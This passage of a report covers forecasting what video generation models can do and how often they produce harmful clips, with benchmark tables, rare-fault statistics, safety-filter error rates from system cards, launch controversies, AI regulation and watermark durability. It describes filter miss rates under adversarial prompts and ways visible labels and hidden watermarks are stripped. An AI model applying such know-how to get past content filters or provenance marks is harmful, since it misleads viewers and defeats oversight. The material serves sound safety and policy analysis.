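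The two studies mostly disagree about emphasis. A model that solves a maze in one clip out of seven has some ability to solve mazes but is unreliable. The unreliability matters most to anyone who wants to put the model in a robot, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because a determined user can make a hundred clips and keep one.

A score can understate a model's ability because an untried prompt might work better, but it can also overstate it. A score is too high if the prompt rewriter solved the task instead of the video model, if the model could succeed by guessing, or if the scoring ignores how the model reached the answer. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) measured the effect of ignoring how the model reached the answer. Veo 3.1 was right 66% of the time and Sora 2 70% when judged by the final frame alone, but both fell below 30% when the whole video had to be valid. The maze scores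 for Veo 2 and Veo 3 don't have this problem, because software checked every frame for illegal moves.

### Reasoning tests in 2026

The newer tests check the process more strictly. One, published by He and colleagues in August 2026, has 27 kinds of task, such as packing a bag, untying a knot and driving a toy car through a maze. A language model rates how far each clip gets through the task and how well it follows the rules, and the score is the product of the two ratings. VBVR-Pro-Bench, which Luo and colleagues used, has 100 kinds of puzzle, and software compares each clip with the known solution.

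| Model (developer) | VGI-Bench score | VGI-Bench, solved without any violation | VBVR-Pro-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 51.0 | 14.0% | 49.9 |
| H3 (MiniMax) | 44.4 | 12.1% | – |
| Kling 3.0 (Kuaishou) | 44.0 | 9.5% | 39.2 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 36.7 | 6.2% | – |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 32.0 | 5.3% | 30.9 |
| Wan 2.2 (Alibaba) | 21.6 | 2.3% | 18.2 |
| People | – | 97.1% | – |

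The two tests rank their four shared models in the same order. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* reports a third test, on which Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0 score almost the same (3.55 and 3.52), so Seedance's lead depends on the choice of tasks.

People could mark the solution on the picture or describe it, which is much easier than making a video that shows every step without a mistake. Their 97.1% score therefore shows that the tasks are clear and solvable, but comparing it with the models' scores exaggerates the models' disadvantage in reasoning.

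He and colleagues kept a task only if at least one current model solved an easy example and at least one failed. This makes the test good at distinguishing between models, but the test doesn't measure how common such tasks are, so Seedance's average of 51.0 doesn't mean it can do half of all visual reasoning. The judge agreed with people's preferences in 73.2% of comparisons, so small differences between models' scores may not be real.

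Two of the studies also examined how a solution forms while the model removes the noise. In unfinished clips decoded from four open models, He and colleagues found that a wrong solution turned into a right one from one checkpoint to the next in less than 1% of cases, though it often turned into a different wrong one. Newman and colleagues found that on small mazes, the pattern of movement in Wan 2.2's clips was already 93% similar to the final one after 5 of 40 denoising steps.

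Newman and colleagues used this to save computation when searching for good seeds. They ran many seeds for only five steps, scored the blurred results with software, and finished only the most promising ones. The 400 steps needed for ten complete clips are enough to examine (400 − 40) / 5 + 1 = 73 seeds and finish one. Paths longer than about 12 moves rarely fit into a single clip, so the researchers started a new clip from the last frame of a successful one.

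Together, the two methods raised the success rate on long mazes from 7% to 67% without any change to the models. Part of the improvement came from the scoring software, which has the locations of the elf, the gift and the lakes. But a forecaster who had tested the models with one seed and one clip would have badly underestimated what people could do with them.

Further training can raise scores even more, but it doesn't show that the model already had the ability. Training Wan 2.2 on the types of puzzle in VBVR-Pro-Bench raised its score from 18.2 to 67.0. He et al. tested a related version, also trained on synthetic puzzles. Its score rose from 15.3 to 55.8 on tasks that resembled the training puzzles, but only from 29.2 to 35.4 on tasks that didn't. In *ViDecide* (2026), two models with this kind of training solved just 11.3% and 7.7% of a set of multi-step problems. Another design, which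 generates frames in order and determines when to stop, reached 77.9% on a puzzle about connecting dots of the same colour.

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it in this way. A forecast about an open model should therefore give separate probabilities for what people will get from it by prompting and what they will get after further training.

### What a failed test shows

If a model fails in all n clips, its true success rate could still be well above zero. The highest rate that would produce n failures in a row at least 5% of the time is

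p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

- 6 clips: 39%
- 12 clips: 22%
- 100 clips: 3%

MME-CoF could record at most six failures for one prompt, and a model that succeeds more than a third of the time could still fail all six times. A hundred eight-second clips would cost about $56 at Google's November 2026 price of seven cents a second, so cost is rarely a good reason to stop at six clips.

A hundred failures with one prompt, one starting image and one version of the model are evidence about only that combination. They are more convincing evidence that the model lacks the ability if it also fails with other prompts and picture styles, and when the prompt contains the solution. Testing easier versions of the task also helps. If a model solves short mazes and its success rate falls steadily as the path gets longer, its failure on the longest ones probably reflects a real limit. If it fails on every maze, including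 trivial ones, it may be misinterpreting the instruction. A careful report would state "no success in 100 clips with five prompts" rather than "the model cannot do this".

### Dating an ability found after release

Suppose a forecast question had asked whether any video model would solve half of all 5-by-5 mazes within ten attempts by 30 June 2025. Google had announced Veo 3 in May, but evidence that it could do this didn't appear until September, so on 30 June the public evidence pointed to no. The question should therefore state whether later tests of an earlier model count, and allow time for them, perhaps a year.

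For a trend line, the right date for a result is when the model was announced. The maze results belong at December 2024 (14%) and May 2025 (78%), when Google announced the two models. Recording both under September 2025, when the paper came out, would hide the progress between them. Recording only the 78% result under that date would make the ability seem to have appeared four months later than it did.

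When a result depends on a new method, the record should include both the method's publication date and the model's release date. The 67% result on long mazes came from applying a search method published in March 2026 to existing models. People could solve such mazes with these models from that month, but the models had been good enough since their release.

Finding out when a hosted model gained an ability is harder because the company can change the model without notice, as apparently happened with Sora 2. A success in September doesn't prove that the same service would have succeeded in May. Checking that requires clips saved from May or access to the old version, if the company still offers it.

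Before calling an ability new, a forecaster should also run the same test on the previous model. Veo 2 solved 7 of the 50 mazes at least once, so Veo 3 was not the first to solve some of them. This check is only possible while the older model is available. OpenAI ended access to Sora in September 2026, so outsiders can no longer test it for abilities that nobody thought to look for.

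## Estimating what a released model will produce

Once people can use a model, a forecaster has to estimate what it will produce as well as what it can do. Nobody can predict what a particular clip will show, but a few hundred test clips are enough to estimate how often a falling glass will break in the model's videos.

### Why nobody can foresee a single clip

The prompt "a glass falls off a kitchen table" doesn't specify the shape of the glass, the lighting, the camera position or whether the floor is wood or tile. The starting noise determines all of these, and even someone who knows the seed has to run the model to see the result.

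A partial run gives some indication of the final video. As the maze experiments showed, an early denoising step can already reveal where things will move. *Towards Chunk-Wise Generation for Long Videos* (2024) similarly measures how closely a clip made in a few steps resembles one made in 50 steps from the same noise. But this is a way to generate the clip with less compute, not to forecast it, and it requires control over the denoising steps, which a hosted service may not offer.

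The more the user supplies, the less the output depends on the random noise that generation starts from. *Generative Video Motion Editing with 3D Point Tracks* (2025) describes a model that changes the movement in an existing video. A new seed, which changes the noise, altered its results only slightly, mostly in areas that the original video didn't show. A single starting image constrains the output much less. *Towards Chunk-Wise Generation for Long Videos* kept the image the same and changed the noise, and the clips' scores for qualities such as flicker and smooth motion varied substantially.

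The wording of a prompt also affects what the model produces, as Veo 3's results on the symmetry puzzles showed. A prompt rewriter can vary that wording even when users type identical text.

### Good seeds and bad seeds

The best data on seeds come from image models, because images take little enough compute to generate by the million. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo on 22,512 prompts, using the same 1,024 seeds for each prompt, for a total of 46 million images. It measured how far each seed's images were from real photographs, using the image counterpart of Fréchet Video Distance. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best seed scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97. The ranking largely held for a second set of prompts, so it wasn't due to chance.

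Some seeds tended to produce grey pictures or a border around the image, whatever the prompt. The seed also largely determined where a given kind of object, such as a horse, appeared in the image, even when the adjective before it in the prompt changed. A network trained to guess the seed from the image alone was right more than 99.9% of the time. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) reports that some seeds make image models significantly more accurate at drawing the right number of objects in the right places.

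*VisualPrompter* (2025) seems to contradict this. It tested two image models with five seeds on more than a thousand prompts, found that the average scores barely changed, and called the seed's influence negligible. But five random seeds have only about a 10% chance of including one from the best or worst 1%. The paper also measured whether the picture contained what the prompt asked for, which depends less on the seed than layout does.

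Average scores for video can be just as steady. In the April 2026 audit of Physics-IQ, Sora 2's scores on four runs differed by less than one point, although each run produced different clips. A forecaster should still draw a new seed for every test clip. Using one seed throughout, such as 0 or 42, makes a test repeatable, but if that seed is unusually good or bad, it raises or lowers the quality of every clip.

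Differences between prompts can be larger still. *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?* (2026) tried to improve video models by giving them better starting noise. Across 100 prompts, the variation between prompts was large enough to obscure any effect of the new noise.

The amount of variation can also change when a developer speeds a model up. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) compares a new way of training a video model to need fewer steps with two older ones. With eight seeds and one prompt, the older methods gave more uniform poses and layouts. The evidence is a set of still frames chosen by the new method's developers, but it is a good reason to measure rates again when a company releases a "fast" version.

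### Predicting a rate

If the glass breaks in 120 of 200 test clips, the estimated rate is 60%. The usual 95% margin of error is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of clips. Here it gives 53% to 67%, so about 5,300 to 6,700 of the next 10,000 clips should show the glass breaking.

The same formula helps in interpreting developers' claims. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* (April 2026) reports that Lite won 54.6% of comparisons with Veo 3.1 Fast over 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% over 646 prompts that included an image. If each prompt counts as one comparison without ties, the formula gives ranges of 51.5% to 57.7% for text prompts and 43.3% to 51.1% for prompts with an image. Lite was therefore probably better on text prompts, but its apparent loss on prompts with an image could be due to chance.

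### Faults too rare for the test

The formula fails when a test finds no faults, because it then gives a margin of zero. The calculation from the previous section still works, and for more than about 30 clips it simplifies to

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

If none of 300 clips is bad, the true rate of bad clips could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The table also shows the cost of generating eight-second clips at Google's price of seven cents a second, and the time it takes to watch them all once.

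| Clips without a fault | Rate still possible | Price | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $168 | 40 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,680 | 7 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | $168,000 | 667 hours |

A journalist or a small firm could manage the work in the first two rows. The third would take one viewer about four months, working full time.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 clips. A test of 1,000 clips will miss it 99% of the time:

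(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 = 0.99

A million clips will contain about ten such faults, and the chance that they contain none is less than one in 20,000. A developer can therefore test in good faith, find no faults, and still have one reported in the news soon after release.

For a sense of scale, OpenAI's users create 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). At that volume, a fault that affects one image in 100,000 would appear 40,000 times a week, and one that affects one in a billion would appear four times.

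All these calculations assume that the test clips are independent, which they aren't if many of them come from the same prompt. If 1% of prompts always produce a fault and the rest never do, a test of 300 different prompts with one clip each has a 5% chance of missing the problem. A test of 30 prompts with ten clips each also uses 300 clips, but has a 74% chance of missing it. For a fixed number of clips, using more prompts usually gives a better estimate of the overall rate than using more seeds per prompt.

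### Why test prompts give the wrong rate

Users' prompts differ from a tester's. They tend to be shorter, and many come with uploaded pictures or continue an earlier edit. Testers looking for harm also write far more dangerous requests than ordinary customers do, while testers measuring quality may write none. A rate from either test applies to users only after an adjustment for how often each kind of prompt occurs:

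overall rate = sum of (share of prompts × fault rate for that kind)

Suppose a model shows graphic injuries in 2% of clips about accidents and in 0.01% of all others. Accidents make up half of the test prompts but only 1% of users' prompts.

- test: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.01% = 1.0%
- real use: 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.03%

The test overstates the rate in real use by a factor of about 34. A test without any prompts about accidents would give 0.01%, about a third of the real rate. If a plane crash made the news and prompts about accidents rose to 10% of what users asked for, the real rate would increase sevenfold without any change to the model.

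A developer can use its logs to work out what share of prompts is of each kind, but outsiders have to guess. They can at least report a separate rate for each kind, so that others can apply different shares later. Developers' warnings can help them choose which kinds to separate. According to Mediasat, Google admits that Omni 1.2 Flash still struggles with fast sports action, rapid script changes and complex physics, so a sports broadcaster should expect more failures than an average over all subjects suggests.

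### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Researchers at Anthropic and other institutions have developed a way to estimate rare faults without generating millions of outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt can fail to produce a behaviour in one attempt and still have a small chance of producing it in the next. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Most of the risk often lies in the few prompts where it is highest, so they use those to forecast:

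1. Collect several hundred prompts of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each one.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fit a line to them.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The line is straight only after a transformation. If Q(n) is the probability that one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly that of the worst prompt among n, the method assumes

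−ln Q(n) = A · n^(−k)

where A and k come from the fit. This follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of measurements.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst prompt produces a fault 1% of the time and the tenth-worst 0.1% of the time. These correspond to n = 1,000 and n = 100, and −ln Q falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third, as n grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third each time, the forecasts are:

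| Number of prompts | −ln Q | Fault rate of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1%, measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1%, measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

A million prompts should include one that produces the fault in a quarter of attempts, even though the worst prompt in the test seems almost harmless.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for as many as 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. For the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk, which is the worse error for safety, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method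 that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even an error of this size could mean a difference of less than two percentage points. But when someone multiplies a tiny probability by a billion requests, the result is off by the same factor as the probability.

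Most of these results relied on language models assigning a probability to every piece of text, which let the researchers calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence without generating it. A diffusion model gives no comparable number for "a clip with a fault", so the only general way to find a video prompt's fault rate is to generate many clips and count the faulty ones.

Jones and colleagues also tried counting how often the behaviour appeared in 100 outputs per prompt from one language model. Their predictions of whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. For video, generating 100 clips for each of 1,000 prompts would cost $56,000 at Google's price, and watching them would take 222 hours. Even then, a prompt with a fault rate of 0.1% would have a 90% chance of showing no fault in its 100 clips, so the example above would fail at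 the second step. When too few prompts had produced the behaviour, Jones and colleagues increased the count to 500 outputs per prompt.

The method would therefore be practical mainly for faults that the worst test prompts produce in at least a few per cent of clips. A tester could save money by generating a few clips from every prompt and then continuing only with the prompts that might be among the worst ten, as Jones and colleagues suggest. An automatic judge would save viewing time, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of good clips, its mistakes would hide any fault rarer than that.

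Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. They acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model. A forecast based on past prompts can't account for tricks invented later.

### What developers publish about their safety filters

Users see only what passes a model's safety filters. For Sora 2, OpenAI checked prompts before generation, then scanned the frames, the scene descriptions and a transcript of the sound. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is unusual in reporting how accurate its filters were. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, graded the clips, and tested whether the filters separated the harmful ones from the harmless. The card gives the percentages that the filters handled correctly, which the table converts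 to error rates.

| Category | Harmful clips missed | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content with a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

The self-harm filter misses the fewest harmful clips and blocks the most harmless ones, which is what one would expect from a stricter setting.

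These figures don't show how often users saw a harmful clip, because that also depends on how many the model makes:

harmful clips shown = clips made × share that is harmful × share that the filter misses

Suppose one clip in 1,000 would be violent enough to break the rules. A million clips would then include 1,000 that break them, and the filter would miss 49 of those. If the rate were one in 100,000, the filter would miss about one violating clip in every two million clips generated. The card gives only the last factor in the formula, the share of violating clips that the filter misses.

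The same example shows why users complain about refusals. The filter would correctly block 951 clips, but at a 3% error rate it would also block almost 30,000 harmless ones. The real number should be lower if the harmless clips in OpenAI's test came from adversarial prompts too, since those probably look more suspicious than ordinary requests. In the forum post *Omni video editing instantly rejects harmless prompts in Flow and Gemini app*, a Google user reports that the service refused to give a video a green tint. We can't estimate a refusal rate from one complaint, but business customers can count their own refusals. Google's system returns a code for the reason, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*.

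OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category or a margin of error. It adjusted the filters using what it learned from its testers, and the test prompts also came from such testing. If the prompts used to adjust the filters overlapped with the test prompts, the filters would do worse on new prompts than they did on the test. The results apply to the service at launch, when users couldn't upload videos or pictures of realistic people.

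OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports on still images more usefully. It follows every adversarial prompt to the end, so its final column shows the combined effect of the model and the filters.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Harmful image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst version | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5, Flare version | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

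The 1.09% can't be compared directly with Sora 2's 4.9% for violence, because the denominators differ. Sora 2's figure is a share of harmful clips only, whereas this one is a share of all adversarial prompts, most of which led to a safe image. If every blocked prompt would have produced a harmful image, the filters missed 1.09 / (21.9 + 1.09), or 4.7%, of harmful images, which is within the range for Sora 2. If some of the blocked prompts were harmless, the filters missed a larger share.

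The decline from 1.64% to 1.09% may be due to chance, since OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of harmful images shown. OpenAI also warns that the automatic labels may contain errors and that the figures don't represent ordinary traffic.

For extremism, the harmful share fell from 2.56% to 0.00%. The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but all the percentages in that category fit a total of 39, which would make 2.56% a single image. With no failures in 39 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

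Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026) lists the kinds of human and automated safety testing the company did, but gives no error rates. (The card covers an older model, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a separate card for Omni 1.2 Flash, dated 5 November 2026.) Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* describes the violation rates with filters as "low". A company could call a rate of one in 1,000 or one in a million low, but in a service that makes a million clips a day, the first means 1,000 violations a day and the second means one.

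## Deciding on release and writing rules when forecasts are poor

A company that can't estimate how often its model will produce harmful clips still has to decide when to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions. A legislature has to write rules with less information than the company has, and it takes longer to correct a mistake. Both can partly make up for poor forecasts by choosing measures that don't depend on them.

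### What developers assume when they release a model

Before release, a developer can give a limited preview to selected testers. This works if a few hundred people can find in a few months the problems that millions of users would find later. Testers find more problems than the same number of ordinary users would, because they look for them on purpose. But they also make far fewer clips than the public will. If 300 testers each make 20 clips a day for 60 days, they make 360,000 clips, and users of a service that produces a million clips a day would pass that total in less than nine hours.

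Developers can also forbid certain subjects, especially real people. To do this, they only need to foresee a type of harm, such as fake videos of politicians, not how convincing the fakes would be. But a ban on depicting real people also blocks satire, documentaries and people who want to appear in their own videos.

Monitoring after release assumes that the company will notice a problem and fix it before it has done much damage:

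harmful clips before the fix = clips per day × harmful share × days until the fix

If a model produces a million clips a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, 30 harmful clips will get out before a fix that takes three days, and 300 before a fix that takes a month. That may be tolerable for gory accidents. It is much less tolerable for a fake video of a candidate on the evening before an election, because such a video does most of its damage within hours.

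A developer's last resort is to withdraw the model. After OpenAI announced the end of Sora, it took a month to close the app and six months to end developers' access. An emergency shutdown could be much faster, but clips already downloaded would remain. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model. If MiniMax took down its H3 service, everyone with a copy of the weights could keep using the model. Developers of open models therefore need better forecasts before release than developers of hosted ones, because they can't correct as much afterwards.

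### Sora, Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

OpenAI was most cautious with the first Sora. In the almost ten months between preview and release, it gave access to a group of artists and filmmakers, and to experts in misinformation and bias, who tried to make the model produce harmful output. The released product restricted prompts for sexual, violent or hateful content, celebrities and protected characters, and at first OpenAI limited uploads showing real people. Every clip carried a signed record of its origin. Clips had a visible watermark by default, but subscribers to the $200 plan could download them without it. OpenAI had prepared for the kinds of misuse that critics were discussing in early 2024.

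OpenAI had not prepared for what its own testers might do. In November 2024, some of the artists testing Sora published a key that gave outsiders access to it, in protest at what they saw as the use of artists for publicity. OpenAI cut off all access three hours later.

The long preview doesn't prove that caution prevented harm, because nobody knows what would have happened with an earlier release. OpenAI may also have had reasons besides safety for the delay, since it needed time to build the faster version it released.

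OpenAI announced Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and released it to its first users the same day. Users could put themselves into videos, and a moving watermark showed that a clip was artificial. OpenAI allowed copyrighted characters unless their owners objected. Because OpenAI chose this policy, it probably expected the characters to appear and misjudged the reaction. On 3 October it promised rights holders more detailed control but did not say whether it would remove existing clips. Three days later the chairman of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios, criticised the policy. By 7 October, programs that removed the watermark were common.

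OpenAI had thought more carefully about the likenesses of living people than about those of the dead. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams and Kobe Bryant, and families complained. In mid-October OpenAI blocked videos of King and let the estates of other public figures opt out.

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and within days clips of famous actors and characters had spread around the world. Disney sent ByteDance a letter on 13 February demanding that it stop, and Paramount accused it of "blatant infringement". On 16 February ByteDance promised stronger safeguards, but a month later two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch, still wanted the company to shut Seedance down.

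| | Sora | Sora 2 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From announcement to public use | almost ten months | none | less than a month |
| What the developer had prepared for | celebrities, misinformation, sexual and violent clips | misuse of living people's likenesses | unclear |
| What went wrong | testers leaked access | studios objected, families complained, users removed watermarks | clips of actors and studio characters spread widely |
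| First response | access cut off after three hours | promise of more control after three days | promise of safeguards three days after Disney's letter |

These surprises happened because developers misjudged what people would want to make and who would object, not because a model had an ability nobody had known about. ByteDance's problem was the easiest to foresee, because OpenAI had faced a very similar one four and a half months earlier. In January 2026, a forecaster could have given a high probability to "a studio will complain within two weeks of the launch" without knowing how well the model worked.

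Three launches by two companies provide little evidence, and that evidence is biased towards harms the public can see. A film studio notices a viral clip of its characters, but someone who uses a clip to blackmail a classmate doesn't post it where journalists can find it. Public complaints are therefore a poor measure of private abuse.

### Rules triggered by computing power

Lawmakers can't adjust a rule in three days, so what triggers the rule matters more to them. Computing power is the easiest trigger to predict, because a developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training.

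The EU uses this trigger in its AI Act of 2024 for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. The Commission reasons that these formats allow flexible output for a wide range of tasks. Google's researchers got Veo 3 to solve mazes and edit images, which lends this reasoning some support.

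The formula C ≈ 6 · N · D shows where the line falls. For a model with 14 billion parameters, like the larger version of Wan,

D = 10²³ / (6 × 14 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹² patches

Wan divides an 81-frame clip at 720p into 75,600 patches, so the developer would cross the threshold after training on about 16 million such clips, counting repeats. Attention requires additional compute, so the true number is lower. Commercial video models can easily train on that many clips, whereas the largest video runs in the scaling study *Chimera* used only about a hundredth of the threshold compute.

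Crossing it brings mainly paperwork, none of which requires anyone to predict what the model will be able to do. The developer must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open models can skip part of the documentation but still need the copyright policy and the summary.

A second threshold, at 10²⁵ operations, brings heavier obligations. The law presumes that a model that reaches it is among the most capable and poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Learning this in advance requires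 a forecast of the number of operations, which a developer can make almost perfectly.

It is far less clear that computing power tracks what regulators care about. A model that needs 3 × 10²³ operations in a Wan-style design would need only about 4.4 × 10²² in the more efficient design from *Chimera*, so it would fall below the first threshold without being any worse.

Further training raises a similar problem. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Yet training on puzzles raised Wan 2.2's score on one reasoning test from 18.2 to 67.0, probably with far less computing power than that. Even a small model can do serious harm if it is built only to undress people in photographs.

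The Commission treats the first threshold as an indication and allows exceptions in both directions. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the spring 2025 draft proposed 10²² operations and the final version in July raised this tenfold. For the 14-billion model, this raised the threshold from 1.6 million clips to 16 million. A threshold that changed this much within three months is a convenient way to exclude small developers, but it is poor evidence of where risk begins.

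### Rules triggered by measured abilities

A rule could instead apply to any model that has a particular ability. For example, a law could require identity checks for users of every model that can produce a clip of a given person that most viewers believe is real. Such a rule is much closer to the actual concern, but someone has to measure whether each model has the ability.

If viewers believe 45 of 100 test clips, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 55%, so the test doesn't settle whether the law applies. A thousand clips would narrow the range to between 42% and 48%. Even then, the result would hold only for the prompts the testers used. Veo 3's success rate on one kind of puzzle ranged from 4% to 68% depending on the prompt's wording. A developer that wants to stay below a legal limit therefore has a reason to choose wording that works badly. The law would have to specify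 who writes the prompts, how many attempts count and whether the prompt rewriter is on.

A rule would also have to account for later discoveries and changes to a model. Evidence that Veo 3 could solve mazes appeared four months after its announcement, and Sora 2's score on a physics benchmark fell by 70% within half a year under the same version name. A test on the day of release can therefore miss an ability or describe a model that customers no longer get.

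EU law makes some allowance for this. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. To avoid the classification, a developer whose model is above the threshold has to argue that the model lacks such abilities, and test results can decide whether the argument succeeds. This arrangement is sensible as long as tests are unreliable, because a developer can't avoid having to make the argument by testing badly.

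### Duties that begin with the clip

Other rules apply once a clip exists, or once someone complains about one. They need no forecast of what the next model can do.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | more than 10²³ operations, as an indication | documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 Aug 2025; models already on the market by 2 Aug 2027 |
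| EU, systemic risk | more than 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission's decision | testing, risk assessment, incident reports, security | same dates |
| EU, Article 50, marking | a system generates sound, pictures, video or text | machine-readable mark | 2 Aug 2026; systems already on the market by 2 Dec 2026 |
| EU, Article 50, labels | someone uses AI to make a deepfake | clear disclosure to viewers | 2 Aug 2026 |
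| China, labelling rules | a service generates or spreads AI content | visible label and metadata | 1 Sep 2025 |
| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act | a person reports an intimate image or video of themselves | removal within 48 hours | 19 May 2026 for platforms |
| EU, ban on intimate deepfakes | a system is made for them, or foreseeably produces them without adequate safeguards | no sale or use in the EU | 2 Dec 2026 |

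Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, have to tell viewers when a clip is a deepfake. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) confirms that the extra time for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*, which adds that nobody has to label deepfakes from before August 2026 retroactively.

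A voluntary code explains how companies can comply. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, less than two months before the duties began (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, including 103 that signed the part for providers, according to a European Commission list (2026). Signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs.

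ByteDance, Kuaishou, MiniMax and Sand.ai are not on the list, although they made several of the leading video models of 2026. If they offer their systems in the EU, they still have to obey the law, but they must prove in some other way that their marks are good enough. A forecast based only on the number of signatures would overestimate how much of the AI video in circulation follows the code.

China's rules are more specific about what viewers see. A service must put a visible label on a video's opening frame and near the player, and a hidden label in the file. Platforms must check uploads and label a video as AI-generated if they find the hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected if they find other traces of AI generation. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then make them responsible for labelling it and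 keep a record for at least six months.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, covers a narrower harm. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Platforms must remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The law doesn't depend on whether a mark has survived or which model made the clip. But it applies only after publication, when someone has already been harmed and has found out about it. A cropped or mirrored copy also may not count as identical.

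### Whether marks survive editing and reposting

Marking rules are useful only if the marks last until someone checks. A provenance mark can be a visible label, a signed record in the file's metadata, or a watermark hidden in the picture or sound, and each fails in a different way.

Users can crop, cover or erase a visible label. Software was doing this automatically to Sora 2's label within a week, even though the label moved around the picture.

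A signed record is hard to forge, but a video can easily lose it. Anyone who films the screen gets a new file without the record, and many platforms strip it when they convert an upload. In October 2025, Washington Post journalists uploaded a Sora video with such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it did so in the description, where many people don't look. The test used only one video, but platforms handle uploads automatically, so the result probably applies to most clips they received at the time.

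A hidden watermark stays with a picture through ordinary copying and is meant to withstand compression, but it can still be removed deliberately. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added noise to watermarked images and had a model reconstruct them, much as a diffusion model makes a picture in its last steps. This removed between 93% and 99% of the marks made by one robust method, whereas ordinary distortions removed at most 3%. The experiment used still images and older watermarks, so it doesn't give a removal rate for today's video.

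The drafters of the EU code accept that no single technique is good enough. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) therefore requires two layers for video, a signed record and a hidden watermark. How much the second layer adds depends on whether the two fail together. Suppose the record survives in 10% of reposted clips and the watermark in 80%, independently of each other. Then at least one survives in

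1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 82%

of cases, hardly more than with the watermark alone. The record is still worth having because it can hold more information, such as when and with what tool somebody made the clip.

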